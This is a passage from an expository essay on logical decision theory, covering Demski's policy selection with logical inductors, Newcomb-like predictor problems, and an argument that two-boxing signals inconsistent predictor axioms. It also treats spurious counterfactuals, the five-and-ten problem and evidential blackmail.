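An agent can also separate the early decision from the later calculation by choosing a policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein had already named policy selection as one of two promising ideas in decision theory. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) applied it to an agent's own mathematical reasoning. The agent treats the results of its later calculations as observations and decides beforehand how to respond to them.

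The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a simulated betting market. The traders are programs, and the price of a sentence is its probability. The prices improve as the market runs, because traders that bet badly lose their money and proofs of more theorems come in. An agent with time for n steps could run them all and take the action that looks best according to the final prices, Pₙ, but by then the prices may reveal the prediction.

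*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* has the agent stop first at a much earlier stage, m = f(n), and choose a policy there. One example is f(n) = log(n). If n is a million and the logarithm is in base 2, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps. The rule for choosing is

best policy = argmax over p of Eₘ[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ].

Here Eₘ is the expected value according to the prices at stage m, and "argmax" picks the policy with the highest expected value. U(x) is the payoff in problem x of a long sequence. The agent faces problem n, but at stage m the market may not yet trade sentences that mention numbers as large as n. The agent therefore considers an unspecified problem x in which it would also choose its policy at stage m. It then runs the market to stage n, gives Pₙ to the chosen policy, and takes the action the policy returns.

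Now and then the agent tries a policy at random. Otherwise it might wrongly believe that an option worth $10 would cost it $10, never take it, and never find out. The set of policies must also grow slowly, because if the agent compares too many at once, the one with the highest estimate will tend to be one the market has overestimated.

In this setting, stronger axioms and more computing power are no longer separate advantages, because a logical inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger theories. Demski therefore restates the problem in terms of time alone. The agent can run the market to stage n, while the predictor can run it only to an earlier stage g(n). The agent can see exactly what the predictor will do, but if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can also see which policy the agent chose. A policy of one-boxing regardless of what Pₙ reveals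 about the prediction then leads to a full box.

The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to one-box, the agent does best to one-box with a probability just above that. It gets the million every time and the extra $1,000 about one time in twenty, an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, and that confidence matches the agent's true probability p of one-boxing, the average payoff is

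1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the agent one-boxes every time.

Unlike a short search for proofs, an early stage of the market can give a high probability to the predictor being right without a proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A weaker theory may be unable to prove their consistency.

### How early is early enough

The method depends on choosing f well, because the market's prices are still poor if the agent chooses its policy too early, and the agent already knows what it should have ignored if it chooses too late. Demski gives no principle for finding the right point. He calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", although one that solves more problems than any other he knew of.

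Counterfactual mugging shows the tradeoff in how early an agent chooses its policy. A predictor tosses a coin. On one result, it asks the agent for money. On the other, it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. Before the toss, an agent expects to gain from being the kind that pays. In the logical version, a calculation, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even, replaces the coin. An agent that uses policy selection pays as long as the market can't work out the digit by stage f(n). With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to calculate, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies and must take seriously possibilities that a little more calculation would rule out.

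In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If the agent chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it chooses to plant them. But if it starts with axioms about itself, or with data from its senses, it may be able to infer that it exists before it chooses.

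Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage of the market, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the stage at f(n). Demski replied that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much could give up control to entities that people don't think exist. If it ignores too little, it could miss chances to coordinate with others who reason as it does.

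More generally, an agent needs to think for a while before it has decent beliefs about long calculations, and the results of that thinking are themselves observations, so it can't choose sensibly before making any observations. It also stays with whatever policy it picks. Demski thought a clever policy might compute what other policies would do and copy them, but he would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. He was also fairly sure that policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, however slowly f grows.

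Other forum writers have debated whether an agent could be built so that no information ever harms it. They discussed Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who learns that the other is committed to going straight does best to swerve, so each driver has a reason to commit first. One writer proposed a program that first tries to agree on a fair outcome and, if that fails, sometimes goes straight anyway, so that the other driver gains nothing by refusing to cooperate. The reply was that an agent can be safe from all harmful information only if it chooses everything in advance from its starting beliefs. In a complicated world, those beliefs will leave out much that the agent would later want to act on.

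### Whether the problem is fair

Causal decision theorists can deny that a remedy is needed. Their usual reply, that such problems merely reward irrationality, goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1981. This reply is stronger here than in the original Newcomb's problem because, once the agent has run the predictor, the evidential calculation also favours two-boxing.

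A causal decision theorist can still approve of some early choices. If the agent could rewrite its own code before the predictor reads it, the change would causally affect the prediction and would be well worth making. The dispute is about an agent whose predictor has already finished, so the agent's early reasoning can no longer affect what is in the box. Defenders of an early choice answer that the predictor ran the same calculation as the agent, so the two results have to match, as they do for Soares and Fallenstein's identical programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who writes the agent's code before the prediction doesn't need to settle this dispute, and can choose the program that will earn about a million dollars over the one that will earn $1,000.

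But every decision theory loses on some problems. Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* started with one that punishes every agent except those that choose the first option in alphabetical order. No general method of choice can do well on that problem and on every other. One defence of Newcomb's problem is that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how. Leong doubted that this defence covers a predictor that can follow only simple algorithms.

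One writer replied that the problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and that Drescher's problem came out of attempts to understand bargaining. (The same writer claimed to have invented the game in which two players write down numbers, which others had credited to Slepnev.) The writer found it unsatisfactory that better prediction should harm an agent. Leong answered that some games work this way, since a player who becomes too rational may give the others a reason to remove it. He also suspected that a theory that did well on these problems would do badly on others.

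The writer countered that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits it, so a theory that does well on both kinds should be possible. But the agent would have to recognise the problem early enough for the predictor to follow its choice. A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* similarly suggested that the agent look for such problems at the very beginning and decide at once how to handle them. Demski replied that the market's first beliefs would not be good enough to detect them.

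Formal definitions of fairness don't settle the matter either. One participant in Leong's discussion had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas about provability. Drescher's problem fits none of them, and the participant had found no such class for ordinary programs without oracles. Another participant pointed to a definition that does include Drescher's problem. It uses a long sequence of rounds in which the agent and the predictor both have access to the history of all earlier rounds. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it will eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever code produces it, so only the agent's policy matters in the long run.

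### Repeated rounds and steep discounting

Repetition makes the problem fairer, but it also gives the agent an ordinary reason to one-box, because its choice now affects what the predictor does in later rounds. Even a causal decision theorist will give up $1,000 today for a million tomorrow if they care enough about later rounds.

Suppose the predictor fills box B whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and earns it $1,000,000 in the next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now, it should one-box when 1,000,000δ > 1,000, that is, when δ > 0.001. This threshold would be higher if the predictor took more rounds to learn.

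Two forum writers disagreed about an agent that discounts the future this steeply. One, who approached decision theory through the study of learning, argued that the agent should two-box because it prefers a short-term gain to a larger later one, and two-boxing gives it that gain. If the agent could make a commitment that the predictor could see, it would do so, taking both boxes now and still finding a full box next round.

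The other, who favoured early commitment, thought the agent was making a mistake in its reasoning, not just expressing a preference as the learning theorist believed. Suppose the predictor has the agent's code, and both have time to think before the first round. The predictor has learned from similar cases and is likely to be right from the start. An agent that would one-box then earns more even in the first round, so steep discounting does not justify two-boxing. The advocate of commitment also described an agent that expects never to meet such a problem again. It has no later rounds to protect, so it two-boxes, and a predictor can anticipate this. If both sides know which round is the last, the same reasoning can extend backwards and lead the agent to two-box in many earlier rounds too.

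The learning theorist asked how the agent could know the predictor would be right in the first round. It might have learned this by meeting a series of predictors, but that experience would also have taught it that one-boxing leads to full boxes. An agent with far more computing power could also work out the prediction and do the opposite, so nobody can assume the predictor will be right. The advocate agreed that the agent could do this but saw no reason why it would.

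They did agree that an agent that discounts steeply enough should two-box if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random. The advocate's main point was that an agent can't make itself predictable if it spends all its thinking time calculating probabilities and decides only at the end, but it could decide partway through and go on calculating. To learn when this helps, it could spend the first part of that time practising on smaller problems, treating each one as if nothing came after it. It might then notice that deciding early often helps. If it noticed too late, two-boxing would probably be the best option left.

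The learning theorist found this reasonable and described an agent that could learn the same lesson from repeated play. The agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that reads its internal state at the start of each round and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that need more computation than the predictor has, in which case the predictor may, for example, defect. The agent can learn from experience that if it cooperates and avoids such programs, the predictor cooperates too. As long as the agent can't exploit the predictor, this is the best result available, and the agent settles on it. In a single round against a predictor that searches for proofs, the agent has no such experience and has to judge for itself how likely the predictor's axioms are to be consistent.

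## Two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent

Suppose the agent plays only one round, thinks the predictor's axioms are almost certainly consistent, and faces a predictor that can follow its calculation. The agent may still two-box, because conditional expected utility values two-boxing using the confidence the agent would have in the axioms if it learned that it was going to two-box. That confidence can be much lower than the agent's overall confidence in them.

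### The exchange under Mennen's post

Mennen's algorithm chooses early, using expected utilities from a logical-uncertainty engine. A commenter on his post about it wasn't sure that the algorithm would one-box, even if the engine rated the predictor's stronger axioms as probably consistent, because the engine might treat two-boxing as evidence that the axioms must be inconsistent. The commenter thought this might be a "spurious counterfactual" and asked for a clean proof that the algorithm does the right thing.

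A spurious counterfactual is a claim about what an action would lead to that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action. In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. The post *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* gives the usual example, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between $5 and $10. If its procedure considers the $5 first, it may take the $5 because it has proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true only because it doesn't take the $10.

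Mennen replied that he had no such proof. He had mentioned the problem as a possible concern when he discussed a predictor with both stronger logic and more computing power, but he now thought it more serious. He thought the algorithm would behave reasonably only if the agent didn't trust itself too much. He expected this to have terrible consequences in problems with a sequence of decisions, where an agent has to rely on its own later choices. He wrote that he would ideally replace the conditional expected value with something closer to a counterfactual, but he had no coherent way to specify what that would mean.

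The next comment asked whether the worry should be reversed. The agent might believe that the axioms are probably consistent, but two-box because it thinks they would be inconsistent if it one-boxed. The agent has this reason to two-box only if an inconsistent predictor leaves the box empty. If an inconsistent predictor fills the box, the agent expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and only $1,000 from two-boxing against a consistent predictor, so it one-boxes.

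The reply to that comment set out the reasoning in the original direction. The agent considers what would explain its two-boxing. It may have done something stupid, which it can't rule out but should be able to treat as extremely improbable. Much more likely, the predictor's reasoning is inconsistent. An inconsistent predictor puts the million in box B whatever the agent does, so two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the agent is confident enough that the predictor is inconsistent, it expects more than $1,000,000 from two-boxing. One-boxing can't pay more than $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

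By Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it can't rule out that its own reasoning is unsound. It can still assign a low probability to being wrong, as people do when they trust their own arithmetic.

As the reply pointed out, the argument applies only if the predictor is built to fill the box when its axioms are inconsistent. According to the reply, an agent that reasoned this way would be wrong to trust itself with high probability, but a good design would let an agent trust itself that much without being wrong.

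The writer later added, without giving a reason, that this isn't a spurious counterfactual. One difference is that the agent in the $5 and $10 problem never takes the $10, so it never discovers its mistake. The agent in Newcomb's problem acts on its belief about two-boxing, so if the axioms are consistent, it opens box B and finds it empty.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

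1. If I two-box, then either I have made a mistake or the predictor's axioms are inconsistent.
2. I hardly ever make mistakes.
3. A predictor with inconsistent axioms fills box B whatever I do.
4. Therefore, if I two-box, box B is almost certainly full, and two-boxing is worth more than $1,000,000 on average.

Premise 1 follows from the set-up. The predictor's theory can verify the agent's actual run, so if it proves that a two-boxing agent one-boxes, it must be inconsistent. An agent that two-boxes against a consistent predictor therefore finds an empty box and gets $1,000, while agents that one-box get a million. Premise 1 counts this as a mistake.

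The step from the premises to the conclusion is less secure. Premise 2 makes a mistake unlikely, but the agent also thinks the axioms are unlikely to be inconsistent, so it has to compare the two explanations. Someone who adds up a long bill twice and gets two different totals has what looks like a proof that arithmetic is inconsistent. Even someone very good at adding will conclude that one of the totals is wrong, because they are far surer of arithmetic than of any sum they have just done. The agent can conclude that box B is almost certainly full only if it is much surer of its own choice than of the predictor's axioms.

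### How sure of itself the agent has to be

Nobody in the thread gave any figures. The model that follows, with its numbers, is only an illustration and comes from no published source. It uses three of the agent's probabilities:

- d is the probability that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, before the agent takes its own choice into account.
- s is the probability that the agent two-boxes if the axioms are consistent.
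- t is the probability that the agent two-boxes if the axioms are inconsistent.

Assume for now that a consistent predictor is always right and that an inconsistent one always fills the box. There are four possible cases:

| Case | Probability | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, axioms consistent | (1 − d)(1 − s) | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One-box, axioms inconsistent | d(1 − t) | Full | $1,000,000 |
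| Two-box, axioms consistent | (1 − d)s | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two-box, axioms inconsistent | dt | Full | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing pays $1,000,000 in both of its cases. The value of two-boxing is the average of the last two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(two-box) = [1,000(1 − d)s + 1,001,000dt] / [(1 − d)s + dt].

This is greater than 1,000,000 exactly when

dt / ((1 − d)s) > 999.

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the agent is to two-box if the axioms are inconsistent than if they are consistent. The 999 comes from the prizes. Compared with one-boxing, two-boxing gains $1,000 if the axioms are inconsistent and loses $999,000 if they are consistent.

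Suppose that the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that the axioms are inconsistent (d = 10^-6), and that it would certainly two-box if they were (t = 1). The value of two-boxing then depends on s:

| s | Probability that the axioms are inconsistent, given two-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 99.9999% | $1,000,999 |
| 10^-9 | 99.9% | $1,000,001 |
| 10^-8 | 99.0% | $991,099 |
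| 10^-6 | 50% | $501,000 |
| 10^-3 | 0.1% | $1,999 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | $1,001 |

In this model, greater self-trust makes the agent choose worse. The two actions are worth the same when s, the agent's probability of two-boxing by mistake, is about one in a billion. An agent that puts s at one in a thousand still one-boxes, because if it two-boxed, that would almost certainly be a mistake. An agent that puts s at one in a trillion two-boxes, because it considers a contradiction in the axioms more likely than a mistake of its own.

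Greater doubt about the axioms has the same effect. If the agent is only 99% sure they are consistent, the balance point is about one in 99,000, so even fairly modest self-trust leads it to two-box.

A less reliable predictor also strengthens the argument a little. Suppose that a consistent predictor fails to find the proof for 1% of one-boxers and leaves their boxes empty. One-boxing is then worth about $990,000, and the balance point for the agent with d = 10^-6 rises from one in a billion to about one in 90 million.

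An agent with s = 10^-12 avoids dividing by zero when it values two-boxing. But *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* warns, citing Demski and Garrabrant, that assigning "impossible" events a low but non-zero probability doesn't adequately deal with the absurd conclusions an agent can draw from them. In the model, for example, the value of two-boxing comes from dividing one tiny probability by another, so tiny errors matter. If the engine overestimated the chance of two-boxing with consistent axioms by one in a billion, the value would fall from $1,000,999 to almost exactly $1,000,000. An error ten times as large would make one-boxing clearly better. A logical inductor, which could serve as the engine, gives no useful guarantee about probabilities conditional on such rare events.

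### What happens if the agent accepts the argument

Suppose an agent starts with s = 10^-12 and t = 1, calculates that two-boxing is worth $1,000,999, and takes both boxes. It never learned whether the axioms are consistent. It would go through the same steps and make the same choice either way, so its true probability of two-boxing with consistent axioms was 1, not 10^-12. When s and t are both 1, learning that it two-boxes gives the agent no evidence about the axioms, and two-boxing is worth $1,001.

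The writer in the thread identified this fault. The agent relied on its own good judgement to reach a conclusion that it was bad judgement to act on. If it notices this in time, it can go back to one-boxing. It may then think it is again very unlikely to two-box if the axioms are consistent. If it still thinks it would two-box if they are inconsistent, the argument for two-boxing returns.

An agent could escape this cycle if it kept t at 1 and gradually became more inclined towards whichever action looked better. Two-boxing looks better when s is below one in a billion, which raises s, and one-boxing looks better when s is above that, which lowers it. The agent settles near that threshold, two-boxing against a consistent predictor about once in a billion games. This costs it an average of about a tenth of a cent per game.

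Mennen's algorithm takes the action with the higher value, even if the difference is only a dollar. If its engine gives t = 1 and any s below the balance point, the algorithm always two-boxes, and the engine's value for s is badly wrong. An engine that modeled the algorithm accurately enough would therefore never assign those two values together. But the algorithm chooses early, when the engine may not yet have computed how the algorithm will respond to the engine's probabilities.

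Occasional random choices would prevent the problem in this model by keeping s from becoming too small. The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* already makes such choices, though for another reason. If the agent two-boxes at random once in 2,000 games and d = 10^-6, two-boxing is worth only about $3,000, because the agent can expect nearly all of its two-boxing to be random. These random choices cost it about $500 per game on average. Two-boxing at random once in a hundred million games would also be enough, and would cost about one cent per game.

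The agent has to actually randomize. If it merely told itself that it two-boxes once in 2,000 games, that belief would be false, and a good engine would correct it.

### What an inconsistent predictor does with box B

Premise 3 is true of some predictors and false of others. If its axioms are inconsistent, a predictor that searches only for proofs of one-boxing will eventually fill the box for every agent. The predictor in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* acts on the first proof it finds of either choice. Inconsistent axioms prove both choices, so its action depends on the order in which it checks proofs.

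Suppose the predictor checks shorter proofs first and the agent two-boxes. The record of the agent's run is one proof that it two-boxes, while a proof that it one-boxes may have to derive a contradiction from the axioms. If the record is shorter than that derivation, the predictor finds the record first, correctly predicts two-boxing, and leaves the opaque box empty. A predictor with inconsistent axioms can therefore predict every agent it meets correctly, as long as the record of each agent's run is shorter than the derivation of a contradiction.

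If the proof of the contradiction is shorter than the record, the predictor can find it first. It can then prove either prediction in only a few more lines, and the two proofs may be the same length. Which one it finds first may depend on a trivial detail, such as whether the program checks the symbol 1 before the symbol 2.

Let r be the probability that an inconsistent predictor fills the box for an agent that two-boxes. Two-boxing is then worth

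1,000 + 1,000,000 × r × P(axioms inconsistent | two-box).

Even if the agent is certain that the axioms are inconsistent given that it two-boxes, two-boxing is worth more than $1,000,000 only if r is above 0.999. If the agent has no idea which proof comes first and sets r at one half, two-boxing is worth at most $501,000, however much the agent trusts its own reasoning.

The same predictor might wrongly leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes. If the agent would one-box whether or not the axioms are consistent, and d is one in a million, it loses $1,000,000 this way with probability at most 10^-6, which lowers the expected value of one-boxing by at most $1.

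An agent that can read the predictor's code could work out the search order and might find that r is close to 1. Its own running time then matters, because an agent that decides quickly leaves a short record, which the predictor is likely to reach before any contradiction. Deciding quickly therefore weakens the argument for two-boxing if the predictor acts on the first proof it finds, but not if it looks only for proofs of one-boxing and ignores the record.

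The designer could remove premise 3 by having the predictor leave the box empty whenever it finds a contradiction. If the predictor first searched for a proof of 0 = 1, up to a length that covered every contradiction that could mislead it, two-boxing would never pay more than $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, the consistency of the predictor's axioms matters only if it affects which proofs the predictor finds. By contrast, in the decision problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, however long the shortest contradiction is. Suppose the predictor checks proofs of up to N symbols, and the record of the agent's run takes h symbols. If the predictor found a proof that a two-boxing agent one-boxes, that proof and the record would together give a contradiction about N + h symbols long.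 If the shortest contradiction is much longer than that, the predictor makes no mistake about this agent.

d should therefore be the probability of a contradiction that would lead the predictor to fill the box, and s should cover all other cases. This d may be far smaller than the probability that ZFC is inconsistent, since mathematicians are more likely to have noticed a short contradiction than a long one. If d is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the balance point for s moves to about one in a trillion. The agent with s = 10^-12 then values two-boxing at about $1,000,001, only a dollar more than one-boxing.

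### Whether the agent's choice depends on consistency

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that t = 1, so that the agent would certainly two-box if the axioms were inconsistent. The results depend mostly on this assumption, and premise 2 doesn't justify it. Suppose instead that the agent is equally likely to two-box whether or not the axioms are consistent, so that t = s. Two-boxing is then no evidence about the axioms, and it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000d dollars. This comes to $1,001 when d is one in a million and $11,000 when it is one in a hundred. These values are the same whether s and t are both one in a thousand or both one in a trillion, so an agent can trust itself almost completely and still one-box.

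The argument works only if t is greater than s by a factor of 999(1 − d)/d. This factor is about 99,000 when the agent is 99% sure of the axioms (d = 0.01), and about a billion when d is one in a million.

An agent might arrive at such a large factor by mistakenly trusting itself to take whichever action actually pays more. Two-boxing pays more if the predictor is going to fill the box anyway, and one-boxing pays more if the predictor is consistent, so an agent that always took the better action would have s = 0 and t = 1. But a program can't match its choice to a fact that has no effect on its calculation. The agent can reasonably expect only to choose well given what it knows, and if it has learned nothing about the axioms, it knows the same things in both cases.

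*Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* uses the example of a cook who is almost certain not to touch a hot stove but knows what would happen if they touched it. A variation on this example shows the flaw in the agent's inference. Suppose a cook touches the stove only after checking that it is cold. Anyone who hears that she touched it can infer that it was probably cold. She can't use that inference as a reason to touch it without checking, because her touching it is good evidence that it is cold only if she checks first.

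The agent too might search for a contradiction in the predictor's axioms, and two-box if it finds one the predictor will also reach. Before searching, it could correctly say that if it ends up two-boxing, the axioms are probably inconsistent. But once it has searched and found nothing, it knows it has no such reason to two-box. If it two-boxes anyway, it does so for another reason, which may have nothing to do with the axioms.

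A real connection could arise if the agent's probabilities depended on the predictor's axioms, as they might if the agent used a logical inductor that had learned to trust those axioms. If the axioms are inconsistent, some of their theorems are false, and these false theorems could lead the agent to two-box when it otherwise wouldn't. Then t could be much greater than s. With d = 10^-6, t = 0.01 and s = 10^-12, two-boxing is worth about $1,000,900, so the connection doesn't have to be strong if the agent is nearly certain to one-box when the axioms are consistent. This is close to the problem in *Troll Bridge*, where the agent's action is evidence against its own logic.

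Two-boxing is most strongly tied to inconsistency if, before choosing, the agent finds a proof in ZFC that it one-boxes. If ZFC is consistent, the proof can't be wrong about a program that halts, so the agent will two-box only if it misread the proof, which makes s tiny. If ZFC is inconsistent, the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent one-boxes, and t might be one in a hundred. With these values, the agent should take both boxes.

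Suppose the agent finds a ZFC proof that it one-boxes and responds by two-boxing. ZFC then proves both that the agent one-boxes and, from the record of its run, that it two-boxes. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, as the agent supposed, and if the predictor fills the box, the agent gets $1,001,000. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that would respond this way can never find such a proof before it chooses, so an agent that two-boxes only on finding one isn't misled about the axioms. The rule that an agent takes any action it has proved it won't take prevents misleading proofs in a similar way.

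Without such a proof, the agent may still expect that one exists, because it expects to one-box and knows that the predictor's theory can verify its run. But if it learned that it was going to two-box, it should stop expecting a proof of one-boxing and expect the theory to prove that it two-boxes, which a consistent theory would also do.

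## What an action indicates and what it brings about

The misled agent asks how likely the predictor's axioms are to be inconsistent, given that the agent two-boxes. That probability reflects what two-boxing would indicate, not what it would bring about, since taking an extra box can't make ZFC inconsistent. The commenter who raised the worry suspected a different error, a spurious counterfactual like "if I take the $10, I get nothing" in the choice between $5 and $10. An agent can avoid that error and still accept the inconsistency argument.

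### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent that chooses between $5 and $10 is a program that knows its own code. It searches PA, up to some large limit on length, for proofs of sentences of the form

"if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

An agent that follows this rule takes the $5, even though the rule looks sensible. Let R be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

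1. Suppose that PA proves R. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of R is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of R is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if PA proves R, then R is true. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's code, so PA proves "if PA proves R, then R".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves R. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

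Because the search has a limit, step 5 needs the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, as FairBots do. R is true, PA has proved nothing false, and the agent has followed its rule correctly. With a much shorter search, the agent would have found no proof and taken the $10.

In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Demski and Garrabrant, a reader objected that people easily take the $10. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the $10 may also have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs are harmless because the person takes the $10 anyway. The program's absurd belief is about taking the $10, so it never does so and never tests the belief.

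Searching in a different order prevents the mistake. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe starts with the best outcome, as LaVictoire's does, and looks for any action that provably leads to it. Here it would first look for an action that leads to $10. It can't find a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10, because it would then take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved something false. It finds a proof that taking the $10 leads to $10.

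The same search still goes wrong when applied to what another program could have done. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low" in a game that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that this program never returns "Medium", so PA also proves "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3". The search may therefore pick "Medium" as the program's best option.

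Another commenter on *Decision Theory* proposed that the agent always keep an infinitesimal chance of taking either action. It would look for a proof that its payoff is some linear function of p, the probability that it takes the $10. Garrabrant answered with a case where the agent has a twin with identical code. Both face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. He assumed that an agent that proves its payoff equals two conflicting functions of p takes the $5 by default.

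The agent can prove that the twins act alike, which makes its payoff 5 + 5p. If it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, its payoff is 5 − 5p, since taking the $10 would then earn nothing. These two payoff functions conflict, so the agent takes the $5, and so does its twin. Therefore, if PA proves that both take the $5, both do, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that both take the $5. The commenter replied that if both twins have a tiny chance of acting otherwise, neither can prove that they will act alike. Garrabrant argued that the proposal implicitly relies on a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, which someone could draw in the wrong place.

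### Good evidence, bad reason

The inconsistency argument uses a conditional probability, which has one definite value whenever the agent has some chance of taking the action. It doesn't depend on an "if" sentence that is true only because its first part is false. When the agent doesn't take the $10, "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, but so is "If I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

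The agent assigns probability d = 10^-6 to the axioms being inconsistent. It two-boxes almost certainly if they are inconsistent (t close to 1) and with probability s = 10^-12 if they are consistent. If these figures describe the agent's habits accurately, an onlooker who sees it take both boxes should conclude that the axioms are very probably inconsistent.

The onlooker infers from the choice what probably led to it. The agent is still making the choice, and nothing it does will change whether 0 = 1 can be proved from the axioms of ZFC.

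Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar error in an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions. It would take the better one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. Conditional expected utility may therefore rank the worse action first, even though taking the better action wouldn't cause the damage.

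They also describe a case, Evidential Blackmail, in which someone can exploit this error for money. An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She messages the agent to ask for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and she predicts it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts it will refuse. The message explains all this.

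An agent that receives the message can correctly reason that if it pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one. Conditional expected utility therefore favors paying, because the agent would lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that pays receives the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and its expected loss, calculated before the researcher acts, is $100.2 million. An agent that refuses loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, which is $0.6 million on average.

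### Three ways to value two-boxing

Most decision theories value an action by its average payoff on the supposition that the agent takes it, and they differ in how the agent should suppose. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, calls such theories suppositional. In one version, the agent divides the possibilities into cases K and keeps its present probability for each case. Within each case, it conditions on the action a:

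Pₐ(s) = Σ P(K) × P(s | a and K).

The choice of cases decides what the agent holds fixed. With a single case that covers everything, the formula gives conditional expected utility. If the cases are "box B is full" and "box B is empty", it gives the causal calculation. A third possibility is to use the cases "the axioms are consistent" and "the axioms are inconsistent". For the agent with d = 10^-6, s = 10^-12 and t close to 1, the results are:

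| What the agent holds fixed | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,999 |
| Whether box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Whether the axioms are consistent | $1,000,000 | $1,001 |

In the causal calculation, this agent is almost sure that the box is full because it is almost sure that it will one-box. If it became sure that it would two-box whether or not the axioms are consistent, it would put the chance of a full box at one in a million. One-boxing would then be worth $1 and two-boxing $1,001. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the agent believes.

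If the agent holds consistency fixed, the prediction varies with the action, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000d dollars, where d is the agent's prior probability that the axioms are inconsistent. Two-boxing has the same value for an agent that is equally likely to two-box whether or not the axioms are consistent. One-boxing is still worth $1,000,000, so the agent would take both boxes only if d were at least 99.9%.

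This result does not depend on s or t, so an agent that holds consistency fixed can trust itself to any degree without being led to two-box, which is what Mennen and his commenters wanted.

### Which mathematical facts to hold fixed

The agent's program has only one output. If it one-boxes, then "the agent two-boxes" contradicts arithmetic, just as "7 is not prime" does. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a program returned something it doesn't. To evaluate one, the agent has to give up some mathematical facts and keep others.

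Suppose that ZFC is consistent, the agent one-boxes, and the predictor has found a proof that it does. When the agent considers two-boxing, it can't keep all of the following:

- The agent two-boxes.
- ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes.
- ZFC is consistent.

If the agent supposes that it two-boxes and still assumes there is a proof that it one-boxes, then on that supposition ZFC is inconsistent, the box is full, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. If it instead assumes that ZFC is consistent, then there is no such proof, the box is empty, and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

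The proof is a definite string of symbols that a machine can check line by line, so supposing that the string isn't a proof means supposing something just as impossible as a contradiction in ZFC. Keeping consistency fixed still seems natural, since it is a general fact about ZFC and the proof only reflects what this agent happens to do. The calculation that does this gives a sensible answer because whoever set it up chose the right cases by hand. Mennen couldn't specify a general rule for that choice.

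Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts at a general rule. One represents the world as a graph, with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. The agent changes the output at that node and follows the arrows. In the boxes problem, the algorithm and the consistency of the axioms would each have an arrow to the prediction. With no arrow from the algorithm to consistency, the graph gives two-boxing its value of $1,001.

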